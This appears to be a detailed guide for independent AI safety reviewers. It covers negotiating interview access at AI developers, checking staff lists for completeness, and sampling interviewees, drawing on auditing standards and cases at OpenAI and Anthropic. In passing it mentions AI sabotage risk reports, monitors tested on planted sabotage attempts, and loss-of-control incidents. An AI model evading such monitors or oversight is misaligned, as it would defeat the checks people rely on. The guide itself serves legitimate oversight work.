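If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, Transluce first raises it with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. This is better than having no way to appeal, because the contact's refusal isn't final and the committee is not part of the management whose decision is in question.

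Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks, starting in early December, with the holidays in the middle. If the contact, the executives and the committee each took a week to answer, a dispute about one interview would take up half the pilot. Transluce's announcement gives no deadlines for any of these steps. Without deadlines, a developer could keep someone away from a reviewer by answering slowly instead of refusing.

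### Developers' reasons for restricting contact

OpenAI says it designed its protocols to balance deep access with security, confidentiality, oversight and the independence of the assessments. The company had several security failures in 2026, and leaks of trade secrets and safeguard details are a serious worry because anyone who breaks into a reviewer's account, or deceives a reviewer, gets whatever that reviewer has heard.

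But these worries are about subjects, and a developer can restrict subjects without restricting people. Anthropic's terms with METR mostly restricted subjects, while OpenAI's terms with Apollo restricted people. If a developer bans questions about how it makes training cheaper, the reviewer can still ask a post-training engineer who knows those methods about discarded tests. If the developer leaves that engineer off the interview list, the reviewer can't ask the engineer about either subject.

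The best argument for OpenAI's approach is that subjects are hard to keep apart in conversation. An engineer explaining why a test failed may accidentally reveal something about the model's design. A company can carefully brief twenty approved employees on what to avoid, but not several thousand. This is a real advantage, though the list of approved employees isn't the only protection. OpenAI can vet Transluce's staff, have them work in a secure environment on its premises, and request redactions before publication. With these protections, an engineer's slip reaches only a handful of people whom OpenAI has screened.

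Staff time is a weaker reason to limit interviews than it sounds. If each of Apollo's six reviewers held three half-hour interviews a week for 17 weeks, the interviews would take about 153 hours of employees' time, or roughly one month of one person's work at a company with thousands of staff. This leaves out preparation and the time lost to interruptions, but even double or triple the figure would be small. A shorter review with a large team could be more disruptive for the few people who know the subject, but a cap on each employee's interview hours would deal with that.

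OpenAI also told NPR, much as Anthropic had said in September, that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Transluce will document its conditions using the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, so reviewers at least have a common format for reporting them. The lack of a standard for the evaluations themselves explains why OpenAI's terms differ from Anthropic's, but it isn't a reason to choose the narrower terms. Whatever terms the first few reviewers accept may well become the standard.

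Critics of the pilots mostly judge OpenAI against what it promised. Von Arx told NPR that an employee who could discuss the company's business only with "whitelisted coworkers" would be a strange sort of employee. She also objected that no reviewer can read OpenAI's internal Slack, which would show what staff discuss among themselves. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that auditors need real employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back. thezvi adds that none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

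The critics seem to be right about the promise, since an approved list falls well short of the open contact that employee-like access implies. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, defended the pilots by saying that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may be true, but it doesn't address Von Arx's complaint, which wasn't about access to models.

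Korbak's objection to specific jobs is less convincing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) favours reviews that verify or falsify particular claims by a developer, because a reviewer can reach a definite answer about a definite claim. OpenAI could hold Apollo to four claims and still let it ask anyone in the company about them. Most of what a reviewer loses under Apollo's terms comes from the limits on whom it can question, so a reviewer could reasonably accept a narrower scope in exchange for removing those limits.

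### Whether the law gives a right to meet staff

A reviewer can't count on the law to provide access that the contract leaves out. Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and further information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate a model, with outside experts if it wants them, and request access to the model and its source code. Neither article mentions interviews with the company's staff. These powers belong to the Commission, so a reviewer invited by a developer can't use them.

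A state law that requires a developer to undergo an audit doesn't necessarily require it to let the auditor interview employees. A reviewer working under Illinois's SB 315 or California's 2026 audit laws should check whether the law requires the developer to make employees available and specifies who chooses them. If a law only requires the developer to supply the information needed for the audit, the developer can argue that documents are enough, and the two sides will have to negotiate who chooses the interviewees.

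Whistleblower protections help employees reach the authorities. OpenAI says its Raising Concerns policy makes clear that staff may report to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's office. The company also runs an anonymous line for internal reports. A reviewer such as Apollo isn't a government agency, so an employee who talks to it has no obvious protection under these rules.

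Courts can compel people to answer questions. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in some 80 incidents. Each side in a civil case can usually question the other's employees under oath. That is a stronger right than any reviewer has, but lawsuits come after the harm and take years. OpenAI also links its pilots to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The accord is voluntary, so a reviewer couldn't use it to enforce an interview.

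For now, a reviewer's right to choose interviewees comes from the contract. If a developer claims that documents and model access are enough, the reviewer can cite Brundage and colleagues' recommendation of staff interviews, but still has to negotiate who chooses the interviewees.

### Clauses to ask for

The first clause below is the most important one for a reviewer to keep. The numbers of days and names are suggestions, and a six-week review needs shorter deadlines than a permanent one.

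1. The reviewer may publish how it came to meet each group of interviewees, including who proposed them and whom the developer refused. This comes first because a reviewer with poor access can still write an honest report if it is free to describe that access. Apollo calls its own version of this right essential, and OpenAI granted it, so other developers will find it hard to call the request unreasonable. As a fallback, the two sides can agree a description of the rules before the work starts, which the reviewer may print unchanged. A reviewer who can't get even that should probably turn the job down.

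2. The reviewer may ask to interview any current employee, by name or by role. The developer has two working days to refuse, must do so in writing, and may only give reasons from a list in the contract, such as security or a legal duty. If the developer insists on an approved list, the reviewer should ask for a fixed number of additional interviews, perhaps ten, that the developer can't refuse. Ten guaranteed interviews are worth more than an unlimited right to make suggestions. The developer doesn't know in advance whom the reviewer will pick, so it gains less by keeping awkward people off its list.

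3. The developer tells all its staff in writing that they may talk to the reviewer, which subjects are off limits, and that it won't discipline anyone for a conversation that keeps to those limits. Without this, the reviewer may choose exactly the right person and hear nothing. A developer may be unwilling to promise so much to everyone. It could instead name a lawyer who will tell any employee within a day whether a subject is allowed, and agree that the company is bound by the answer.

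4. Any employee may contact the reviewer, and the reviewer doesn't have to tell the developer who did. Developers will resist this more than anything else here, because they lose track of what has left the building. A reviewer could offer to report the subject of each approach and keep the name back, which lets the developer object if the subject is secret. If the developer still wants names, they should go to a board committee and not to the employee's managers.

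5. The reviewer may publish what employees say, without naming them, once the developer has checked the text for trade secrets and security risks. If the developer wants an attestation rule like OpenAI's, the reviewer should ask for three changes to it. The developer answers within five working days. It declines only if the statement is false or secret, and it says which. The reviewer may also report how many employees held an opinion without any attestation, because no company can sensibly vouch for what its staff think.

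6. Disputes about interviews go to someone outside the management chain, who decides within three working days, and any days lost are added to the end of the review. Small developers may have nobody suitable, in which case the two sides can name an outside arbitrator in the contract. If the developer won't accept a deadline, the reviewer can ask for what Transluce has, which is direct contact with a board committee and the right to send it the unredacted findings. That won't produce the missing interview in time, but the committee will at least hear about it from the reviewer.

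## Building a complete list of the people who could be interviewed

A reviewer who is allowed to interview anyone still needs a list of the people who could be interviewed. Statisticians call this list the sampling frame. In a safety review, the developer usually supplies it, often as an export from the staff directory. Anyone missing from the list can't be selected, however fairly the reviewer draws names from it, so the reviewer should check the list for missing people before drawing any names.

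### The rule from financial auditing

Just as safety reviewers can't interview everyone, financial auditors can't check every transaction, so they check some and draw a conclusion about the rest. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on sampling, defines the population as the set of items the auditor selects from and wants to draw conclusions about. Every item must have a chance of selection, and the auditor must obtain evidence that the population is complete.

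PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the equivalent standard from the US regulator of company auditors, explains that an auditor can't find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find sales that a company made but didn't record, the auditor starts from shipping documents and looks for each shipment in the sales records.

If a safety reviewer interviews ten people from a directory of 40, the interviews can support a conclusion about those 40. But if 60 people did the work, the reviewer has learned nothing about the 20 missing from the directory as a group.

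This problem can be easy to miss when a review covers a large number of items. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its models after security incidents in 2026 and reported three incidents. US Rep. Casar's office asked the company which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether it could affirm that there had been no other incidents. People outside the company cannot judge whether there were others without knowing what the runs covered.

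The developer's assurance that the list is complete is not enough, because a head of evaluations may sincerely believe it includes everyone and still have forgotten the contractors. Under the PCAOB's audit evidence standard, *AS 1105*, auditors who rely on information produced by the company should test its accuracy and completeness, or test the controls meant to ensure them. Asking staff is not enough by itself to support a conclusion that a control works.

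### Testing the list in both directions

The reviewer can start from the list, take a name, and look for evidence that the person did the work. This finds people who don't belong on the list, such as an engineer who changed teams before the project began, or a director who is nominally responsible for the monitor but has never worked on it. If 20 of the 60 people on a list did no relevant work, a reviewer who picks names at random will waste about a third of the picks.

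The reviewer can also start from records of the work and check whether everyone who appears in them is on the list. This can find people missing from the list, whereas checking that everyone on the list did the work cannot. If a reviewer confirms that all 40 people in a directory did the work, there could still be 50 others who did it and aren't in the directory.

The records used to check the list need to be independent of it. A code repository logs who changed what as the work happens, usually long before anyone plans a review. A list of contributors that a manager writes for the reviewer is no better a check than the directory, because the manager will probably forget the same people both times. The PCAOB also treats evidence auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they obtain indirectly, so the reviewer should preferably run the search, or watch someone run it, instead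 of accepting a finished spreadsheet.

The test can be short. In a PCAOB example, an auditor who finds no deviations in a sample of 60 can accept the risk that the true deviation rate is above 5%. If a directory were missing 5% of contributors, 60 names drawn at random from complete records would all appear in it only about 5% of the time. With 20 names the chance is 36%, so a check of that size would often miss a small gap, but it would almost certainly expose a directory that omitted a quarter of the contributors.

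### Working through a developer's records

The reviewer first decides who belongs on the list, based on the claim under review. For a claim about one monitor, the list might be everyone who built, ran, labelled or used its tests. For a claim that models never misbehaved during internal use, the list is everyone who used the models internally.

Auditors who test a control should ideally select items from the whole period under audit, but a staff directory normally lists only current staff. If a risk report covers February to July, the reviewer should ask for the directory as it stood in each of those months and combine the copies. The organisation chart shows teams and reporting lines, though it won't show that an engineer spent six weeks on loan to another team.

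Next, the reviewer compares the combined directory with records of the work. The access agreement should already give it a right to see them.

| Record | Whom it can add | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Author lists of evaluation reports | Researchers on loan, internal reviewers | People whose results the report left out |
| Code history | Engineers who wrote or changed a test, including those who have since moved | People who ran the test without changing it |
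| Owners of training runs and other computing jobs | Whoever launched a run, including an abandoned one | People who only studied the results |
| On-call rotas (who handles faults, and when) | Engineers who deal with failures at night | Staff who don't take shifts |
| Incident records | Whoever reported a fault, fixed it or approved an exception | Anyone who knew of a fault that nobody wrote up |

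Published reports name some of the people who could be interviewed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and two internal reviewers. If Anthropic gave a safety reviewer a list of people who had worked on that report and any of these six were missing, the safety reviewer could quickly tell that the list was incomplete. Finding all six would be only weak evidence that the list was complete, because they are the easiest people to remember.

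Code history is becoming harder to use for identifying people to interview. Anthropic's models now write a large majority of the code that goes into its production systems, so the name on a change may belong to an AI agent. The reviewer then needs to know who started the agent and who approved the change.

Some people may appear in none of the records. A reviewer can estimate how many by comparing two records, much as ecologists estimate an animal population by catching animals on two occasions and counting how many they catch both times. If the code history contains 30 people, the incident records contain 20, and 15 appear in both, the estimated total is 30 × 20 / 15, or 40. The two records together contain only 35 different people, so about five may be in neither. The method assumes that appearing in one record doesn't make a person more likely to appear in the other. In practice it usually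 does, so the estimate tends to be too low. The method also can't detect a group that is excluded from both records, such as contractors without access to either system.

### Contractors, vendors and outside testers

Developers pay outside firms to supply people who rate models' answers, write training examples and try to provoke bad behaviour. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic as listing data-labelling services and paid contractors among the sources of training data for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. These people work with the models all day but may not be in the staff directory.

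The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes an example from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are automatic filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside workers give feedback on its models. Roughly 50,000 people, vetted by their vendors but not by Anthropic, had access and had about 133 million exchanges with the models. ai.rud.is's *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the same figures.

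Anthropic later searched the transcripts and flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Its staff read those 62 and 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk.

The case still matters for interviews because vendors' workers were in a position to notice that the filters were off. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out in February, while they were still off, and Anthropic now says that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A reviewer who had asked that month for everyone relevant to biological safeguards would probably have received a list of Anthropic employees, even from a manager trying to be complete. A vendor's worker who spent weeks asking a model dangerous questions might have mentioned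 that nothing ever blocked the answers, or might equally have assumed that this was intended. There is no public account of any of these workers raising it.

The choice of record also affects who ends up on the list. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged conversations. A reviewer who looked for outside workers in the log of flags would have found none. A list of accounts on the feedback platform would have included them, because it didn't depend on the filters working.

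In April 2026, Anthropic also learned that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. They had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The company found out through a tip from someone outside its staff.

A reviewer can choose interviewees from a table of account numbers, vendors and types of task, without needing 50,000 names. If the developer passes on a vendor's staff list, the reviewer should find out whether anyone edited it on the way, or ask the vendor for a copy directly. PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to make a similar check on electronic information that a company received from outside, for financial years starting on or after December 15, 2025.

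Outside testers belong on the list too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the incidents the company had reported took place in third-party environments. The people who ran those environments may know more about what happened in them than anyone at Anthropic.

### Forty names and forty-six contributors

Suppose the developer in the earlier example, which claimed a 96% catch rate for its monitor, gives the reviewer a directory of 40 people who worked on the monitor. The reviewer goes through the code history, job records, on-call rota and incident records and finds 46 contributors, including all 40 from the directory and six who aren't in it.

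The reviewer has to compare names to know this, because comparing only the totals can give the wrong answer. If three of the 40 had done no work on the monitor, the directory would include only 37 of the 46 contributors and omit nine.

The reviewer asks the developer about each of the six:

- One is an old username of somebody already in the directory. The reviewer merges the two entries.
- One engineer moved to a product team in April and goes on the list.
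- One researcher is on parental leave. She goes on the list with the date of her return, and the reviewer contacts her before then only if she is willing.
- Two people work for a labelling vendor and labelled the planted sabotage attempts. They go on the list, and the developer tells the vendor in writing that they may talk.
- One engineer left the company in May. A contract that covers only current employees won't help here, so the reviewer lists him separately and approaches him itself. He may have signed a confidentiality agreement that limits what he can say.

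The list now has 44 people, plus one former employee. The two vendor workers, who were not in the directory, are probably the best people to ask about the 150 attempts that the team dropped because their labels were doubtful.

The reviewer should also ask why people were missing from the list. IAASA notes that when errors share a feature, the auditor may decide to identify every item with that feature and extend the tests to them. If the directory contains only employees, it omits all the vendor's workers, including any who left no trace in the records, so the reviewer should get the vendor's staff list before treating the figure of 44 as final. The reviewer should worry more if the only thing the missing people have in common is that they had criticised the test.

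The reviewer shouldn't quietly replace someone on the list with a colleague because they are hard to reach. Auditors who select a properly cancelled cheque may examine another instead, but if the paperwork for a valid payment is missing and they can't check it any other way, they count it as an error. Treating a missed interview as a bad sign would be too harsh, since a researcher who is unavailable because of a new baby may have nothing bad to report. But the reviewer should record her as not interviewed instead of counting her among those who raised no concerns. METR found a similar mistake in Anthropic's February report, whose summary of a staff survey counted one missing response as a negative one.

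### When the developer withholds names

A developer may refuse to hand over a full list of names because privacy law may limit what an employer can share, and because a list of everyone who guards a model's weights would help anyone planning to bribe or deceive them. The reviewer can still draw a fair sample of employees without the full list.

A reviewer can ask for people by role, with enough detail that only one person fits. Asking for "whoever was on call for the monitor on the night of March 12" prevents a manager from choosing the interviewee, as they could if the reviewer asked for "an engineer from the evaluations team". The reviewer can also pick pieces of work at random, such as ten code changes or on-call shifts, and ask to meet the person responsible for each. Random selection favours people who did a lot of the work, so it may miss someone who raised one objection and moved to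 another project.

Another way is to use anonymous staff numbers. The developer replaces each name with a number in both the directory and the records, so the reviewer can run the same tests as before. The reviewer sees each person's number, team and level and draws some of the numbers, and the developer then introduces the people they belong to. A dishonest developer could send somebody else, so the key linking numbers to names can go to an outside lawyer before the draw, and the lawyer can confirm each match. The numbers hide very little in a team of four, where team and level may be enough to identify someone.

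The simplest solution is probably to let one reviewer read the full list on the developer's premises. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing sensitive information to part of an audit team on site, under a strict confidentiality agreement. That reviewer could check the list, draw the sample and take only the sampled names off site. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to analyse material that is too sensitive to share. For example, a program could compare the directory with the code history and report only the mismatches.

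If the developer refuses all of these, the interviews can still be useful, but the reviewer should say that the interviewees came from a list it could not test. An auditor who can't examine a selected item should consider whether the reason reflects on management's integrity, and a reviewer can do the same with a refusal. Security is a good reason to withhold names, but it seems a weaker reason to withhold staff numbers or refuse a supervised reading on site.

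## Drawing a sample across teams and seniority

Suppose a reviewer has a list of 200 people who worked on a model or its safeguards, has checked it for missing names, and has time to interview 15 of them. Ten of the 200 know that a team dropped some test results before reporting the score, but the reviewer doesn't know that anyone on the list has this information. Whether any of the ten is interviewed depends mostly on how the reviewer chooses the 15.

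Most guidance on sampling is about making estimates. An auditor estimating the error in a company's invoices, for example, needs a sample that resembles the whole, and one odd invoice changes the estimate only a little. Safety reviewers sometimes want an estimate too, such as how many staff trust a particular evaluation. But to find an omission from a safety case, one informed person can be enough, because that person can tell the reviewer which files to ask for, whether or not the other interviewees are typical.

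### Ways of picking names

*Audit sampling*, a guide from the accountancy body ACCA, lists five main methods of selecting a sample that the international auditing standard recognises: random, systematic, monetary unit, haphazard and block selection.

In random selection, everyone on the list has an equal chance of being chosen. The reviewer can number the names and let a computer draw 15 of them. This prevents the developer's and reviewer's preferences from affecting who is chosen, and lets the reviewer easily calculate the chance of missing something.

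Systematic selection means taking names at a fixed interval, such as every tenth or every fiftieth, from some starting point. FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 530 Audit sampling*, an older edition of the standard, warns that the interval may match a pattern in the list. Staff directories often have such patterns. If a directory lists teams of ten with the manager first, a reviewer who starts with the first name and takes every tenth one after it will interview only managers.

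Monetary unit sampling gives larger sums a larger chance of selection. The nearest equivalent for staff is to draw code changes or on-call shifts at random instead of names.

In haphazard selection, the auditor follows no set technique but tries to avoid conscious bias, such as skipping items that are hard to locate. A reviewer could do this by picking names while scrolling through the directory, but not by taking whoever answers the first email, because that leaves out people who are hard to reach. The PCAOB accepts haphazard selection for getting a representative sample, but the FRC says it is unsuitable for statistical sampling, so the calculations below don't apply to haphazard samples.

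A block is a run of neighbouring items, such as one whole team or everyone on the rota in one week. Auditors rarely use blocks to draw conclusions about the rest, since neighbours tend to resemble one another. A block is much more useful when a reviewer already knows where to look. If a monitor failed on a particular night, for example, the reviewer should probably interview everyone who was on shift.

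Purposive selection means picking a person because of what they are likely to know. Auditors do something similar with items they aren't willing to leave to chance, such as a payment so large that an error in it could distort the accounts by itself. The PCAOB tells them to examine all such items and sample only from the rest. A reviewer could likewise decide in advance to interview the engineer who ran the final version of a test, and sample only from the other employees.

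Each random interview in the example has a 5% chance of reaching one of the ten. If the code history points to an engineer who has a 50% chance of knowing about the dropped results, a purposive interview with that engineer is worth about 13 random ones. But purposive selection only works for problems the reviewer already half suspects, so a reviewer who relies on it entirely will mostly confirm or refute their own guesses.

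Referral means adding an interviewee because another interviewee named them. Researchers use it to find people who appear on no list, but it also helps with a complete list, because staff often know who knows something. If each of the ten had just one colleague, different for each, who would point the reviewer to them, then 20 people could lead the reviewer to the dropped results, and a random sample of 15 would include at least one of them about 81% of the time. The reviewer needs to keep an interview free to follow the lead. Referrals tend to stay within a circle of friends or allies, so they are a poor way to estimate how many staff hold an opinion.

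### The chance of missing everyone who knows

If *N* people are on the list, *K* of them know about a problem, and the reviewer interviews *n* at random, the chance of missing everyone who knows is

C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* people from *a*. The top of the fraction counts the groups of interviewees that contain nobody who knows, and the bottom counts all possible groups.

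Calculating the odds one interview at a time gives the same number. The chance that the first interviewee doesn't know is 190/200. If the first doesn't know, the chance that the second doesn't either is 189/199, and so on down to 176/186 for the fifteenth. Multiplying the 15 fractions gives a 0.45 chance that none of them knows, so about 55% of the time the reviewer meets at least one person who does.

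The detection probability is the chance that at least one interviewee knows of the problem and says so. If each of the ten people who know would speak up only half the time, this probability falls from 55% to 32%. Auditors face a comparable "non-sampling risk", which includes failing to recognise an error in a document they examined. Interviewing more people reduces the risk of missing all ten, but helps much less if they all share a reason to stay silent.

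The table gives the detection probability for 15 interviews under several methods. The last column assumes that each informed person decides independently whether to speak.

| How the reviewer picks 15 people | Where the ten who know are | All would speak up | Each speaks up half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 200 | Anywhere | 55% | 32% |
| 8 from one team of 40, 7 from the other 160 | All in that team | 92% | 67% |
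| 8 from one team of 40, 7 from the other 160 | All among the other 160 | 37% | 20% |
| At random from a curated list of 60 | One on the list, nine off it | 25% | 12.5% |
| At random from a curated list of 60 | None on the list | 0% | 0% |

The two rows for a curated list show that a random draw achieves little if the developer has already narrowed the list of candidates. A fair selection of 60 people from the 200 would contain three of the ten on average, and one or none only about 14% of the time. A developer could truthfully tell the public that the reviewer chose interviewees at random from a list of 60, even though the reviewer had no chance of finding the problem.

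The reviewer would need 51 random interviews to have a 95% chance of meeting one of the ten. Few reviewers have time for that, so it makes sense to concentrate interviews where the knowledge is likely to be.

### Dividing the list into groups

A stratum is a group within the list, such as one team or one level of seniority, that the reviewer samples separately. Auditors divide invoices into strata by value or by the controls that apply to them. The PCAOB says this can reduce the number of items they need to examine if the items in each stratum are fairly similar in a way that matters to the audit.

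The most basic reason to use strata is to make sure the reviewer meets someone from each important group. A random sample of 15 from the 200 would include nobody from a ten-person security team about 45% of the time and, if there are 20 managers, no managers about 19% of the time. Setting aside one interview for each group removes both risks.

Dividing employees into strata doesn't help much with finding rare knowledge if each stratum gets interviews in proportion to its size. A team of 40 would get three of the 15 interviews. The reviewer would reach at least one of the ten informed people 59% of the time if all ten were in that team, and 55% of the time if all ten were outside it, compared with 55% for a plain random draw. Giving a team more than its share of interviews helps much more, but only if the informed people are in that team.

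Giving eight interviews to the team of 40 raises the detection probability to 92% if the informed people are all in that team and cuts it to 37% if they are all outside it. A random draw gives 55% either way. The extra interviews are worthwhile if the reviewer puts the chance that the informed people all sit in that team above about one in three. For dropped test results, the evaluations team probably meets that threshold. For a model that behaved oddly when staff used it at work, no single team meets it, and the reviewer should spread the interviews widely. If the ten informed people are scattered evenly, with two in the team and eight outside, the eight-and-seven split gives 56%, so the reviewer loses nothing by using it.

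To compare a written rule with what happens in practice, a reviewer needs to interview managers and frontline staff from the same team. Interviewing two managers from post-training and two engineers from security would cover both levels of seniority, but wouldn't allow that comparison for either team.

Opinions are harder to add up when the reviewer samples some strata more heavily than others. Suppose four of the eight people interviewed from the team of 40 distrust an evaluation, and none of the seven interviewed from the rest of the 200-person workforce do. Four out of 15 is 27%, but that isn't a fair estimate for the workforce, because the reviewer interviewed a fifth of the team and fewer than one in twenty of everyone else. Scaling each group's result to its size gives an estimate of 20 people on the team and none elsewhere, or 10% of the workforce. Auditors likewise estimate the errors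 in each stratum separately and then add them together.

### When nobody mentions a problem

If 15 random interviews turn up nothing, the reviewer can put an upper limit on how many people might still know of a problem. In a large workforce, if a share *p* of staff knew of a problem and would mention it, the chance that none of the 15 did so would be (1 − *p*)^15, which is 5% when *p* is about 18%. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 18% of staff know of a problem that they would mention. On a list of 200 people, the limit is 34, or 17%.

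That is a weak result for a safety review. It means a problem is unlikely to be common knowledge, but the interviews could easily miss one that only ten people, or 5% of the list, know about. If staff would speak up only half the time, the limit for a large workforce rises to about 36%.

How much silence should reassure a reviewer also depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 50% chance of a hidden problem that ten people know about, and a 50% chance of no problem. After 15 random interviews in which nobody mentions a problem, the chance of a hidden one falls to about 31%. After 51, it would be about 5%. If the interviewees all came from a list that included none of the ten, the chance should stay at 50%, no matter how many people the reviewer interviewed.

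### Anthropic's survey of 16 staff

A February 2026 survey of Anthropic's own staff shows how much can depend on a small sample. Anthropic needed to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model had roughly reached the scores at which benchmarks could no longer rule this out, so the company relied mainly on qualitative impressions and the survey. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model could do the job, even with the tool improvements they expected in the near future.

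METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that five of the 16 respondents did not at first choose the most reassuring answer. Anthropic messaged the five directly, and said afterwards that these respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never directly gave the most reassuring answer.

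Even the most reassuring answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", gave little reassurance. Someone who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could soon replace a junior researcher would have chosen it, and so would someone who thought the chance was close to zero. METR rated this a significant issue, along with its doubt that staff can accurately judge how AI affects their own work. METR had run randomised trials on AI and developers' productivity, and was especially sceptical of people estimating the limits of a model they had not used much.

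It treated the number of responses as a minor issue, which seems right. If 15 people drawn at random all give the same answer, up to 18% of a large workforce could still disagree. If 5 of 16 disagree, as they did before the follow-up, the usual 95% range for the workforce runs from 11% to 59%. The treatment of those five answers therefore mattered about as much as any plausible increase in the sample. Both calculations assume a random draw and would not hold for volunteers or people a manager had picked.

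Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages and had no reason to think they put strong pressure on anyone, but it noted that people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. A reviewer could reduce this bias by also following up with a few randomly chosen people who gave the reassuring answer, since some of them may have misunderstood the question too.

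In *The Memo*, lifearchitect (2026) quotes the same part of the system card, which gives staff estimates of how much the model had raised their productivity. The estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152% and a median of 100%. If all 16 participants gave an estimate, leaving out the highest one would lower the mean to about 115%. An average from so few people depends heavily on who is included.

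One employee who had got the model to do two weeks of research unaided would be better evidence on whether it could replace a researcher than 15 who had never tried. An average may therefore be the wrong measure for that question. A reviewer repeating the exercise should pick some of the heaviest users on purpose, draw others at random, and report the two groups separately. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording, an answer such as "<1% chance", and a better description of how long participants had used the model and with what access.

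METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from this model automating research was very low. But it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own evaluations and months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

Staff judgement is likely to matter more as tests become less informative. The investment platform Webull reports that Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low in its August 2026 risk report, but with less confidence, because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models.

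### Published guidance on numbers

The most specific published sample sizes for interviews come from labour audits. The Sedex Members' Ethical Trade Audit (SMETA) is a standard method for auditing factories and other workplaces, and Sedex, the membership organisation behind it, calls it the most widely used social audit method in the world. Sedex's *Minimum Requirements* (2026) sets the number of workers an auditor must interview by the size of the workforce, and recommends numbers for the largest sites.

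The table gives some of these numbers. The last column, which isn't from Sedex, applies the formula above to a workforce at the top of each range, assuming that ten people know of a problem and that the auditor picks at random.

| Workers on site | Interviewed alone | Interviewed in groups | Total | Chance of meeting one of ten who know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–100 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 67% |
| 101–500 | 6 | 20 | 26 | 42% |
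| 501–1,000 | 12 | 30 | 42 | 35% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 20 | 32 | 52 | 23% |
| 3,001–5,000 | 30 | 45 | 75 | 14% |
| 7,501–10,000 | 42 | 60 | 102 | 10% |
| 15,001–20,000 | 55 | 80 | 135 | 7% |

The number of interviews rises much more slowly than the workforce. Above 2,000 workers, auditors may set the minimum number of interviews at the square root of the workforce. This is sensible if the aim is to find conditions that many workers share, such as unpaid overtime. If half of a workforce is affected, ten random interviews will almost certainly include an affected worker, whether the site employs 500 people or 20,000. The PCAOB similarly says that when auditors sample invoices, the size of the population has virtually no effect on the sample size needed unless the population is very small.

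If ten employees have the relevant information, fifteen random interviews will reach at least one of them 55% of the time at a developer with 200 staff, but only 7% of the time at one with 2,000. A few more random interviews won't make up the difference, so a reviewer at a large developer has to narrow the list first, usually to the people connected with one claim in the safety case.

For the 200 people in the example, the SMETA table gives 26 interviews, which would raise the chance of meeting at least one of the ten to 76%. But 20 of those 26 people would be interviewed in groups with colleagues. The chance of interviewing at least one of the ten individually would be only 27%. SMETA also allows six hours for all 26 people, which might be enough to ask about wages but not about how a team built an evaluation.

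Some of the rules that accompany the table would transfer well. Auditors count guards, cleaners, canteen staff and everyone else on site except management as workers, so interviews with managers don't count toward the required number. Auditors should interview the different types of worker, and audit companies must have a way to include the night shift. Sedex's *Introduction to SMETA* (2025) also requires the site to give auditors unobstructed access to everyone they ask to interview.

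ISO 19011, the international guideline for auditing management systems, advises auditors to interview people from appropriate levels and functions who carry out the work under audit. A reviewer could cite this advice if a developer offers only heads of department. But the guideline sets no number of interviews, so it wouldn't settle a dispute about whether four or 40 are enough, and a developer could satisfy it with one willing person from each level.

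Researchers often stop interviewing at saturation, the point at which further interviews produce no new themes. A dozen or so interviews are often enough when the interviewees are fairly similar and answer the same questions. Saturation works for learning how most people see a subject, because a common view soon recurs, but it is a bad stopping rule for a reviewer looking for something rare. Twelve random interviews from the list of 200 would miss all ten informed people about 53% of the time, and by the twelfth the reviewer might well have heard the same account of the test several times. Saturation also comes very quickly when interviewees have prepared together.

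### A plan for twenty interviews

The plan below is for a reviewer with the same list of 200 people and time for 20 interviews. It assumes that four teams did most of the work behind the safety case and include 100 of the 200 people, 40 of them in evaluations. The numbers are a starting point, and a claim about security would justify moving several interviews to security staff.

| Group | Junior frontline staff | Senior frontline staff | Managers | Total |
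|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Post-training | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Security | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Safety research | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random draw from everyone outside these teams | Any level | Any level | Any level | 4 |
| Referrals | Any level | Any level | Any level | 4 |

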